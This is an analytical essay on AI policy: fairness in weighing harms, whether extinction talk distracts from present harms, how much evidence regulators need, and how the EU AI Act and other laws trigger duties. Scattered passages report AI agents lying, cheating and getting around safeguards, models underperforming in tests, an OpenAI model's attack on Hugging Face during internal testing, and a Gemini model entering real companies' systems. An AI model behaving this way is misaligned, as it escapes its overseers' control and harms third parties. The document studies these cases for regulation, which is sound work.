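She could give extra weight to harm to people who are already badly off. If each of the 100,000 people in the opening example counted three times, the second measure would have to reduce the probability of catastrophe by 0.00375 percentage points to match the first, three times as much as before. The choice of weight is a judgement about fairness, so no experiment can show that three is right.

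Another approach compares what each individual stands to lose. Each of the 100,000 people will certainly suffer without the first measure, while each of the 8 billion faces an added 1-in-80,000 chance of suffering as much without the second. Beforehand, every member of the smaller group has a far stronger claim to help. But if the catastrophe happens, all 8 billion people, including the smaller group, will each have a complaint just as strong. Philosophers disagree about whether to compare the claims before or after the outcome is known.

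People whom AI has already harmed may also have a claim to redress that does not depend on comparing total harms. Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 because its police had wrongly arrested him. The city could perhaps have prevented more harm by spending the money on road safety, but that would not have been a good reason to refuse him. In an expected-loss calculation, righting a past wrong has value only if it prevents future harm.

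It also matters who bears the losses from precautions. The table shows a loss of 60 from strict limits if the danger is not real, but not how that loss is distributed. Part of it might fall on the shareholders of AI companies, and part on patients who wait longer for a treatment. Sunstein notes that aggressive regulation of genetically modified food could take away an inexpensive source of nutrition from people living in extreme deprivation. Wealthy countries could likewise restrict AI for everybody's safety while the people with the fewest doctors and teachers bore much of the loss. Without any rules, however, AI companies would keep the profits while exposing everyone else to the risk.

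Measuring losses in money can hide these differences. The American hospital program passed over seriously ill Black patients because it used the cost of care as a measure of illness. A regulator who valued injuries by the victims' lost earnings would make a similar mistake, because an equally severe injury would count for less if the victim were poor.

AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions, objects to the whole method. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp criticise *longtermism*, which they describe as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate present concerns. They say that multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by virtually infinite future generations makes it outweigh any harm to people living today. They call this false precision, because the calculation makes an opinion about probability look like a measurement.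 They accept that nearly everyone thinks extinction would be bad, but they deny that the calculation is neutral, because it favours one moral view over others by including trillions of future lives while leaving no way to measure dignity or justice.

Müller and Spielkamp add that such calculations may give more weight to dangers with short, simple causes. Through a longer chain of causes, violations of human rights could weaken a democracy, which might then be unable to cooperate with others against a global threat. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as AI systems with the wrong goals, but say longtermists give it far less attention. They acknowledge that this possible bias needs empirical study.

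Their criticism is strong against calculations that depend on trillions of people who may never exist, but weaker against concern about catastrophe in general, since 8 billion living people are enough to make the stakes very high. An emphasis on rights does not clearly favour prioritising present harms either, since Druzin and colleagues derive a duty to act against extinction from the right to life. A regulator who puts rights first must still decide how much risk is acceptable, because a ban on putting another person's life at any risk would make driving illegal.

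### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Attention, like money, may be in short supply. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. If warnings about extinction make people care less about discrimination or deepfakes, they harm the groups affected by those problems.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract individual readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers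 used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

Participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table compares people who read headlines about existential risks with the control group. A positive number means the headlines raised the rating. As in the biology trial, a low P means that chance would rarely produce a difference this large. The researchers adjusted the P values because they tested many hypotheses.

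| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
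| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Only one of the results for immediate harm suggests that the headlines distracted people from it. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harm 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. The third study, which had more participants, did not reproduce this result. Its published figures imply a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely there, though small effects in either direction remain possible.

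Participants in every group of the third study considered AI more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and thought immediate harm more likely, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present problems. The careful wording is appropriate because participants saw a few headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the critics worry about years of press coverage.

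The experiments also cannot show what happens to funding or legislation. A participant can rate two dangers highly, but a foundation that gives $1 million to one researcher cannot give the same money to another, and a parliament has limited time for debate. A few officials and donors make many of these decisions, and they may respond more to lobbying or personal connections than to headlines. Concern about extinction could therefore displace present harms from the political agenda even if the public remained just as worried about both.

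There is some evidence on legislation, mostly examples. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, although the Trump administration later revoked it. The British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023 did emphasise existential risk, which Swoboda and colleagues consider natural for an international meeting about global problems. These cases count against the claim that legislators have stopped addressing present harms, but they do not show what legislators would have done without warnings about extinction.

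On funding, they cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive money and that interest in the subject, measured by Google searches, had grown or held steady. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published a well-known letter calling for a pause in AI development, so his side of the debate benefits from this conclusion. Müller and Spielkamp, on the other side, report that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had given $336 million to AI safety research. They also say that its fellowship programme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before he became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy.

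This is evidence that people worried about existential risk have had money and access to politicians, but not that work on present harms lost money or access as a result. Even if funding for AI ethics held steady or grew, it might have grown faster without competition from existential risk. For example, if spending on research into discrimination rose from $10 million to $12 million a year but would otherwise have reached $15 million, that competition would have diverted $3 million a year. To find out whether this happened, researchers would have to follow the decisions of particular donors and committees over time and compare them with those of similar donors and committees that had not taken up existential risk.

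## How much evidence should a regulator need before acting?

In the comparison of policies above, a government decides once, with the evidence it has. A government can also wait for better evidence, but then it has to decide how long to wait. Bengio and colleagues call this problem an *evidence dilemma*. AI systems gain new abilities quickly, but researchers need time to find out how those abilities affect society. Regulators who act too early may introduce rules that do not work or that cause harm, and such rules can be hard to repeal. If regulators wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm that an earlier rule would have prevented.

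The dilemma also arises with risks to particular groups. An education ministry that bans chatbots from schools today might deprive children of useful tutors, but if it waits for a ten-year study of the effects on children's mental health, those children will have grown up by the time the results arrive.

### Acting too late and acting too early

Tobacco is the standard example of acting too late. Researchers in Britain and the United States published studies linking smoking to lung cancer in 1950, but American cigarette packets carried no health warning until 1966. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 not to act without "reasonably positive evidence". They also quote S. J. Green, who helped run British American Tobacco's campaign of delay as its head of research and later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

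Tobacco companies also suppressed independent research and benefited from the resulting gaps in the evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* draws a lesson about transparency from this, but does not claim that AI companies have the same motives. Many AI companies have called for openness.

An American vaccination programme shows the opposite mistake. In early 1976 a new influenza virus infected soldiers at the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey and killed one of them. The government feared a pandemic like that of 1918 and set out to vaccinate the whole population. More than 40 million people received the vaccine that autumn, but the virus never spread beyond the base. In December the government stopped the programme because some people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. According to later research, the added risk was about one case per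 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases.

The officials had good reason to prepare, since a pandemic could have killed far more people than the vaccine harmed. But they could have stockpiled the vaccine until the virus began to spread, as some scientists suggested. That would have avoided the side effects, though a fast-moving pandemic might have reached many people before the vaccine did.

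Two examples cannot show whether governments more often act too late or act on false alarms. Casper and colleagues' historical cases, which include acid rain and the ozone layer, are all of governments that acted too late. A collection of false alarms would suggest the opposite lesson.

### The case for a high standard

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, argue that "highly committal" policy should require strong evidence of the risks it addresses, because significant legislation without such evidence may do more harm than good. They do not define "highly committal", but a ban on releasing a type of model would presumably qualify. In the meantime, they want more research on risks, more openness from developers, and an early-warning system that combines laboratory tests with reports of real-world harm.

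One proposal is for researchers to measure marginal risk, with existing technologies as the baseline. This is sensible, but regulators still have to decide what to do when the measurement is uncertain, as it usually is. In the biology trial described earlier, the 95% interval for how much AI multiplied novices' chance of success ran from 0.74 to 2.62. Whether that result justifies acting depends on who has to prove what. A regulator who wanted proof that AI helps at all would not act, because the interval includes 1, which means no effect. A regulator who wanted proof that AI does not double the chance of success would act, because the interval also includes 2.

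Casper and colleagues quote the investor Martin Casado, who puts the burden of proof on regulators. He would keep the existing rules unchanged until researchers understand the marginal risks of AI, which in effect treats missing evidence as evidence of safety.

The choice of baseline matters too. Bengio and colleagues report that some companies judge a new model partly by how much risk it adds compared with existing models. If each model raised the risk by 5% over the previous one, every release might look acceptable, but after ten releases the risk would be 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Measuring against a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before language models existed, would show the total increase.

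Five days after Bommasani and colleagues published their article, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most advanced models to submit safety plans to California's attorney general, who could have held them liable if their models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Developers would also have had to be able to turn off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

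In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models. It covered only the largest and most expensive ones, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The bill also applied regardless of whether people used a model for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and imposed strict standards on a large model even when it performed basic functions. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", presumably meaning evidence of how AI systems' abilities are developing.

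Newsom's point about size is a good reason to cover some smaller models as well, but a weaker reason to veto the bill, because developers of dangerous small models would be unregulated with or without it. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, finds the veto message hard to reconcile with the bill's main requirement that anyone who spent $100 million on a model write, publish and follow safety protocols of their own choosing. Newsom himself called for safety protocols. But the bill would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It is more reasonable to demand strong evidence for that prohibition than for the duty to publish a plan.

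The evidence Newsom wanted soon began to appear. The California report, which he commissioned at the time of the veto, said in June 2025 that there was now more evidence that AI could help novices with weapons and that models might escape control. Much of this evidence came from developers' own tests, including tests of Claude Opus 4, after which Anthropic added safeguards to the model.

The California report also defines evidence broadly to include computer simulations, tests by people who try to make a system fail, and comparisons with other industries. It points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous harm. The example shows that a regulator can sometimes act before any harm occurs, but it doesn't establish that current predictions about AI are good enough to act on, because no theory comparable to nuclear physics supports them.

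Bommasani was one of the report's two lead writers. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, presented a 2025 version of his group's article in *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*. In that version, the group asks policymakers to help scientists reach a consensus, including on what remains uncertain. Advocates of a high standard have therefore become more concerned with how governments can obtain evidence.

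### Ignorance as a reason to act

Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can justify delaying *substantive regulation*, but argue that it is a reason to adopt *process regulation* quickly. Substantive regulation governs what developers may build, release or use. Process regulation governs how they work, for example by requiring them to test, document and report. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutritional information on the packet is process regulation.

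The two kinds of rule do different amounts of harm when the fear behind them is wrong. Banning a harmless ingredient deprives manufacturers of a useful product, while requiring them to list it only adds some unnecessary words to the label. Researchers can also use the lists to find out whether people who eat the ingredient become ill. Casper and colleagues propose 15 aims for AI policy, all designed to produce evidence.

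| Group | Number | Aims |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | 1 | A public body that studies risks, tests systems and recommends good practice |
| Documentation | 9 | Registering advanced models, describing their size and intended uses, assessing risks internally, having outsiders assess them, planning how to reduce them, reporting on effects after release, and recording security measures, computing resources and shutdown procedures |
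| Accountability | 2 | Giving the authorities full documents and the public edited ones, and letting courts compare a developer's documents with its competitors' |
| Risk-mitigation practices | 3 | Labelling content made by AI, protecting whistleblowers, and reporting serious incidents |

Requiring documentation can also change what companies do. Companies now have a reason not to write down dangers, because a court may later read the records. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that warns companies about engineers who report possible faults by email. If every developer had to assess risks and keep the results, none could protect itself by keeping no records. A developer that had found a danger and ignored it would compare badly in court with a competitor that had dealt with it.

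These aims would help more with catastrophic risks than with group harms. Most of the documentation duties apply only to "frontier" systems, the most advanced ones. The American hospital program and the Dutch benefits model were ordinary statistical tools, so registering frontier models would not have revealed either. To produce evidence about harms like those, a government would need similar duties for any system that makes important decisions about people, however simple.

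Developers may object that so many duties would be too burdensome. Casper and colleagues reply that process rules are generally much lighter than bans, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to carry out some of the most demanding duties, such as risk assessments. This reply works well for those companies but less well for a small firm without a legal department. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on cost or computing power, which would exempt most small firms but also the dangerous small models that worried Newsom. Bengio and colleagues add that developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power while it runs, which a threshold based only on training would miss.

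A second objection is that process rules are a slippery slope, because the information they produce will lead to stricter rules and more lawsuits. Casper and colleagues admit that this happens, but answer that the evidence would still have to persuade officials, and that it would be strange to protect a democratic society from information about the products it uses. This answer is convincing if the information is balanced. But reports of risks and incidents leave out the patients whom a medical system diagnosed correctly, so a regulator who reads only those reports may become too strict, and should collect evidence of benefits as well.

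Process rules can also be hard to tell from substantive ones. A requirement that outsiders assess a model is a process rule if the developer can release the model regardless of what they find. If release depends on their approval, the requirement is substantive, and the argument from ignorance supports it less clearly.

Casper and colleagues find the 2024 article's milestones for researchers too vague, and say that one of them, a classification of AI risks, arguably already existed as the MIT group's AI Risk Repository. They also complain that the article did not disclose five of its 17 authors' ties to technology companies. These ties are a reason to examine the article's argument carefully, but they do not refute it.

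Both groups would ask for strong evidence before a ban, and both want developers to disclose more. But Bommasani and colleagues want further study of which companies transparency rules should cover and how much those companies should have to reveal, while Casper and colleagues would introduce the rules now and improve them later. Introducing a rule now is better if bad drafting would cause only some unnecessary paperwork, but studying it first is better if the rule could expose trade secrets or instructions for an attack, because nobody can take back information after publication.

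### Slow science and fast technology

Cotra is more worried about extinction from AI than most people are, but she advises regulators against accepting weaker evidence so that they can act sooner. She compares science with a court, which refuses to hear rumours about a defendant even though some rumours are true. Such rules slow courts down and sometimes lead to wrong verdicts, but without them the state could more easily punish its opponents. She thinks that if governments relaxed their standards of evidence, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to adopt well-designed AI rules.

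This argument is strong because a lower standard of evidence would apply to everyone. As an example of how the demand for evidence can serve other purposes, Casper and colleagues quote an adviser, Jacob Helberg, who called action against AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem". A regulator who cited the hospital study to dismiss that view would be relying on the same scientific standards that Newsom invoked, and could hardly drop them when assessing the risk of extinction.

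Cotra still fears that science will be too slow for AI, but she hopes that research can speed up. Each new model gives scientists something to test, and they have already seen thousands of examples of AI agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards. She doubts that the evidence will ever be as solid as the evidence against tobacco, but she thinks scientists have a chance of agreeing on enough to justify serious technical standards in time.

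She wrote this in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack supports her view that dangerous behaviour can appear early enough for people to study it. But she and the other investigators needed access to OpenAI's offices and records, which OpenAI was free to refuse. Fast science therefore depends partly on the kind of access that Casper and colleagues want the law to require. It also depends on early warning signs, which might not appear if an AI system could hide its abilities until it was ready to use them.

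### What is more evidence worth?

The value of waiting for evidence depends on whether the evidence could change the decision. The invented losses used earlier for three policies make this easy to calculate. If the probability that the danger is real is 10%, the expected losses are

no rules: 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100

duties to report and test: 0.1 × 400 + 0.9 × 5 = 44.5

strict limits: 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 60 = 64

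Without further knowledge, the government should choose duties. Now suppose that it could learn the truth first. If the danger were real, it would impose strict limits and lose 100. If not, it would have no rules and lose nothing. Before it knows which answer it will get, its expected loss is

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10

Learning the truth is therefore worth at most 44.5 − 10 = 34.5, in the same units as the losses. Economists call this maximum the *expected value of perfect information*, and it varies with the probability that the danger is real.

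| Probability that the danger is real | Best policy without further knowledge | Value of learning the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Duties | 7.95 |
| 10% | Duties | 34.5 |
| 15.5% | Duties or strict limits | 50.7 |
| 50% | Strict limits | 30 |
| 90% | Strict limits | 6 |

Evidence is most valuable at about 15.5%, where the government is undecided between two policies. It has little value at 90%, because the government would almost certainly impose strict limits anyway.

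Real research never reveals the whole truth. Suppose a test gives a warning in 80% of cases when the danger is real and in 10% of cases when it is not. After a warning, the probability of danger rises from 10% to 47%, and strict limits are best. Without a warning it falls to about 2.4%, and duties are still best. The expected loss is

(0.08 × 100 + 0.09 × 60) + (0.02 × 400 + 0.81 × 5) = 25.45

The test is therefore worth 44.5 − 25.45 = 19.05, more than half the value of certainty. A government does not need to wait for proof, because even a test that is often wrong can improve its choice.

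All of this assumes that the answer comes in time. Evidence that arrives after a catastrophe cannot prevent it and is worth nothing for that decision. Let q be the chance that, if the danger is real, it strikes before researchers have the answer. If they finish first, the government can still impose strict limits. At a 10% probability of danger, the expected losses from waiting are

waiting without rules: 10 + 90q

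waiting with duties in place: 14.5 + 30q

The second line includes the full cost of the duties, even though the government could lift them if AI proved safe. Duties are still better whenever q is above 7.5%. If there is a one in five chance that the danger will strike first, the expected loss is 28 from waiting without rules and 20.5 with duties. A regulator can therefore have good reason both to want more evidence and to impose some rules in the meantime.

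The calculation leaves out the main benefit Casper and colleagues claim for process rules, which is that they help produce the answer. It also assumes that the government can change its policy when the answer comes. If early rules become entrenched, as Bengio and colleagues fear, evidence that they were a mistake will be of as little use as evidence that comes after a catastrophe.

### Rules that depend on future evidence

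Legislators can avoid some of the dilemma by deciding now how they will respond if particular evidence appears. Bommasani and colleagues propose a "blueprint" that matches possible developments, such as a new ability or a demonstrated harm, with policy responses. Someone who thinks AI will never help a novice build a weapon and someone who expects it next year can both support a rule that applies only if it happens, since the sceptic expects the rule never to take effect.

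| Instrument | What triggers it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| If-then commitment | A test result above an agreed threshold | The developer adds safeguards or stops |
| Review date | A date set in the law | Legislators renew, change or abolish the rule |
| Staged release | No serious problem in the current stage | More people get access |
| Mandatory incident report | A serious failure or near miss | The regulator investigates and can warn others |
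| Liability | Harm, or in some laws an imminent threat | A court can order the company to pay |
| Insurance | A developer's application for cover | The insurer sets a price and conditions |

Companies already use *if-then commitments* voluntarily. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing serious risks, according to Bengio and colleagues. Typically, a developer promises to add stronger security, limit access and monitor use if a model could meaningfully help novices make and use biological or nuclear weapons. Such a commitment fails if testing misses the ability, which can happen when a model performs worse in a test than it could. It also fails if the company ignores the result or raises the threshold. Outsiders have done little to check compliance, and one study of earlier voluntary promises found that companies had kept them unevenly.

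Most of the companies' plans concern catastrophic risks, but a few cover harms to groups. Nvidia's, for example, includes large-scale unlawful discrimination. The same design would suit many known harms. A law could require police to stop using a face recognition program if, for any ethnic group, more than 1% of searches for people absent from the database returned a match. The British program described earlier would have exceeded this limit at one setting, where the rate for Black people was 5.5%. This threshold is easier to enforce than one for weapons because a laboratory can measure the error directly.

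A *review date* requires legislators to reconsider a rule even if nothing dramatic has happened, but it may come too late. At the seven-month doubling time mentioned earlier, the length of task AI agents can manage would grow about 35-fold in three years (2^(36/7) ≈ 35). Legislators may also renew an outdated rule without examining it, or let a useful one expire because they cannot agree on a replacement.

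With *staged release*, a developer first gives a model to a small group of users and extends access if no serious problem appears. This works best for common problems. If a model seriously harmed one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 users would have about a 90% chance of finding nothing, yet 100 million users would include about 1,000 victims. Trial users may also differ from later users, for example by including no children. Staged release does not protect against harm during internal tests, and the attack on Hugging Face began during such tests. A developer who publishes a model's parameters also cannot return to an earlier stage.

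*Incident reports* are useful only if the law covers the right events. Weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's teams saw unauthorised messages. A duty to report completed harm would not have covered them, but a duty to report near misses might have. If the duty is too broad, the regulator may receive so many trivial reports that it overlooks the important ones. Companies may also report less if they expect every report to lead to a fine. No company can report a harm it does not notice, such as a hiring model's slight bias towards one group.

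*Liability* doesn't require anyone to predict the harm in advance, and a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to look for dangers itself. But the victim must show who caused the damage, which is difficult when one company built the model, another adapted it and a third used it. The job applicants suing Workday have been trying to show this since 2023. Liability is also weak against very large harms, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. A company with $50 billion that caused $1 trillion in damage could pay for at most 5% of it, so it would have much less reason to be careful than the danger warrants. SB 1047 tried to address part of this problem by making developers liable for imminent threats as well as for harm.

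*Insurance* could bring the cost forward, because a developer pays premiums before anything goes wrong. The California report mentions it as a way to give companies a financial interest in public safety. An insurer might charge less for a model that had passed an independent test and more after an incident at a competitor. It could work out the right price for common harms from past claims. There are no past claims for a catastrophe, so an insurer might guess the price, cap its payments or exclude the risk. The premium would then give the developer no reason to prevent a catastrophe. The law could instead require full cover, but if no insurer offered it, the requirement would amount to a ban, even though legislators had not voted for one.

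## What do existing laws do about each kind of risk?

A law needs a *trigger*, a fact that brings its duties into force. Laws on AI mostly use one of four triggers: provable harm, the type of use, an ability the system has shown, or the amount of computing power used to train it. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts, and it can test the system's abilities once training is over. The type of use becomes clear when a customer starts using the system, and any harm comes after that.

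Laws triggered later can rely on better evidence of harm. By the time Detroit paid Robert Williams for his wrongful arrest, it was clear that face recognition could do harm, but he had already spent 30 hours in custody. A rule based on computing power can apply before anyone is harmed, but it also covers models that would never have harmed anyone. Legislators have mostly used the first two triggers against group harms and the last two against catastrophes.

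### Laws that wait for a harm

Some of the laws that protect groups from AI do not mention it. In 2023 iTutorGroup, a company that hired online tutors, paid $365,000 to settle a case under a 1967 American law against age discrimination. According to the federal agency that sued, its software had automatically rejected more than 200 applicants because they were women aged 55 or over or men aged 60 or over. One applicant found out by reapplying with the same details but a later date of birth. The software followed a simple age rule and so may not count as AI, but the law would apply in the same way to a more complicated program.

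The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair business practices, used similarly general powers against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The FTC said the chain's face recognition cameras had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and that this was more likely in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group. A settlement in December 2023 barred Rite Aid for five years from using the technology for security. In the Netherlands, the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 over its use of nationality in the childcare benefits affair. The tax authority had introduced its risk model eight years earlier.

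These cases led to penalties, but only after someone noticed the harm and traced it to a particular company or office. That is easier with sexual deepfakes because the victim can often point to the image. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

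### Banned and high-risk uses in the European Union

The EU's AI Act can restrict an AI system before it has harmed anyone. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* sets out. The first bans have applied since February 2025. They forbid, for example, systems that exploit a person's age, disability or poverty to manipulate them harmfully, and systems that use people's faces or bodies to infer their race, religion or sexual orientation.

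In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It added bans on AI systems that make sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company breaks the new rules if it sells a system intended for this purpose. It also breaks them if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of its system and it has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them, such as filtering requests and detecting abuse. The second rule matters most for general image generators, whose makers don't intend them for this purpose. Users break the rules only if they make the images on purpose.

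The new bans have applied since 2 December 2026, eleven months after people on X began using Grok to digitally undress others. By then the harm was well documented, so legislators could define exactly what to forbid. The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons, medical images or pictures made with consent.

The Act ranks *high-risk* uses one level below banned ones and permits them under conditions. They include using AI to select job applicants, mark students, judge whether people can repay a loan, decide on welfare benefits and assist the police. The duties depend on the system's purpose, so a company that sells a program for ranking CVs has the same duties whether or not anyone has shown that the program discriminates. It must manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep records and make human supervision possible.

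Some organisations must also carry out a *fundamental-rights impact assessment* before they start using a high-risk system, under Article 27 of the EU's AI Act. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, how it could harm them, who will supervise it and what will happen if something goes wrong. Under this rule, the Dutch tax authority would have had to write down that its model could harm foreign parents, and how those parents could complain. But the assessment is a forecast, so an official who did not expect unequal errors could complete it without measuring any.

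The duty also does not cover many organisations that use AI in hiring. The European Commission's *Recital 96* applies it to public bodies, private companies that provide public services such as education, health care and housing, and certain others such as banks and insurers. A supermarket that ranks job applicants with AI does not have to assess the effect on their rights, although the company that sold it the program has duties of its own.

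None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education, credit and policing, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council say they delayed the duties because the technical standards that companies need were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. The National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the delay for a general pause, since the bans and the rules for advanced models remain in force.

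Because of the postponement, the EU can already enforce rules against largely speculative risks from the most advanced models, while people whom an algorithm might unfairly reject for a job or a benefit do not yet have the protection of the high-risk rules. This order reflects practical differences between the rules rather than the strength of the evidence. The model rules apply to a few companies and depend on one central office, while the high-risk rules need standards and inspectors for thousands of products in 27 countries. Laws on discrimination and data protection still apply, but they mostly help after the harm is done.

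The Omnibus also makes group harms easier to find. To compare a system's errors by ethnic group, an auditor needs to know who belongs to which group, but European privacy law strictly limits the use of such information. The original Act made an exception for companies that develop high-risk systems. The Omnibus extends this exception to organisations that use those systems and to other kinds of AI, where the data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It does not add a new duty to look for bias.

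### The most advanced models in EU law

A *general-purpose model*, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can perform many different tasks, so its developers cannot list all its uses in advance. The Act therefore regulates the model itself. All developers of such models have duties such as publishing a summary of their training data, and developers of models with *systemic risk* have more. Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk because it includes large-scale damage to fundamental rights as well as to health and security.

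According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in this class if tests show "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent abilities or impact. The law presumes such capabilities when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the elementary calculations that computers perform on numbers. A common rule of thumb for language models is

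training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are words or parts of words. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 200 billion parameters it would need 1.8 × 10²⁵ and cross it.

Legislators use computing power as a proxy for what a model can do. It is useful because developers can calculate it in advance and cannot lower it by making the model do badly in a test. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Act's computing threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies then developed.

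But the computation needed for a given ability falls as methods improve. Suppose it halves every year. If a model takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train today, an equally dangerous one would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ in three years, a quarter of the threshold. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which transfers some of the large model's abilities using a fraction of the computation.

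The Act addresses this in two ways. Under recital 111, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the threshold should be adjusted over time and supplemented with measures of ability. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. *Annex XIII*, also published by Mishcon de Reya, lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the data, the computing power, test results and the number of users. EU law therefore uses the threshold as a first filter, but a model's demonstrated capability can also lead to its designation.

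Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes how to do this. It requires signatories to examine four dangers in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show another way that they obey the law. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

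Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could talk to developers but not enforce the duties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum fine for OpenAI would be a little under €400 million based on its 2025 figures, according to ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz*.

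A regulator with these powers also needs to recognise a dangerous model. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* reports that the Commission has hired METR, Epoch AI and the testing company EquiStamp to help it spot signs of loss of control. METR has worked with some of the companies the Commission supervises, which gives it useful experience but makes it less independent than a public laboratory would be.

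### What European enforcement shows so far

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of receiving its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, external testing and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, although this duty, one of the law's simplest, had taken effect a year earlier.

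It was unclear whether the AI Act covered the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents, because the Act regulates products on the European market and these models were still in testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test, and that legal experts doubted how far the EU's powers extended. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the rules do not apply during the test phase but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

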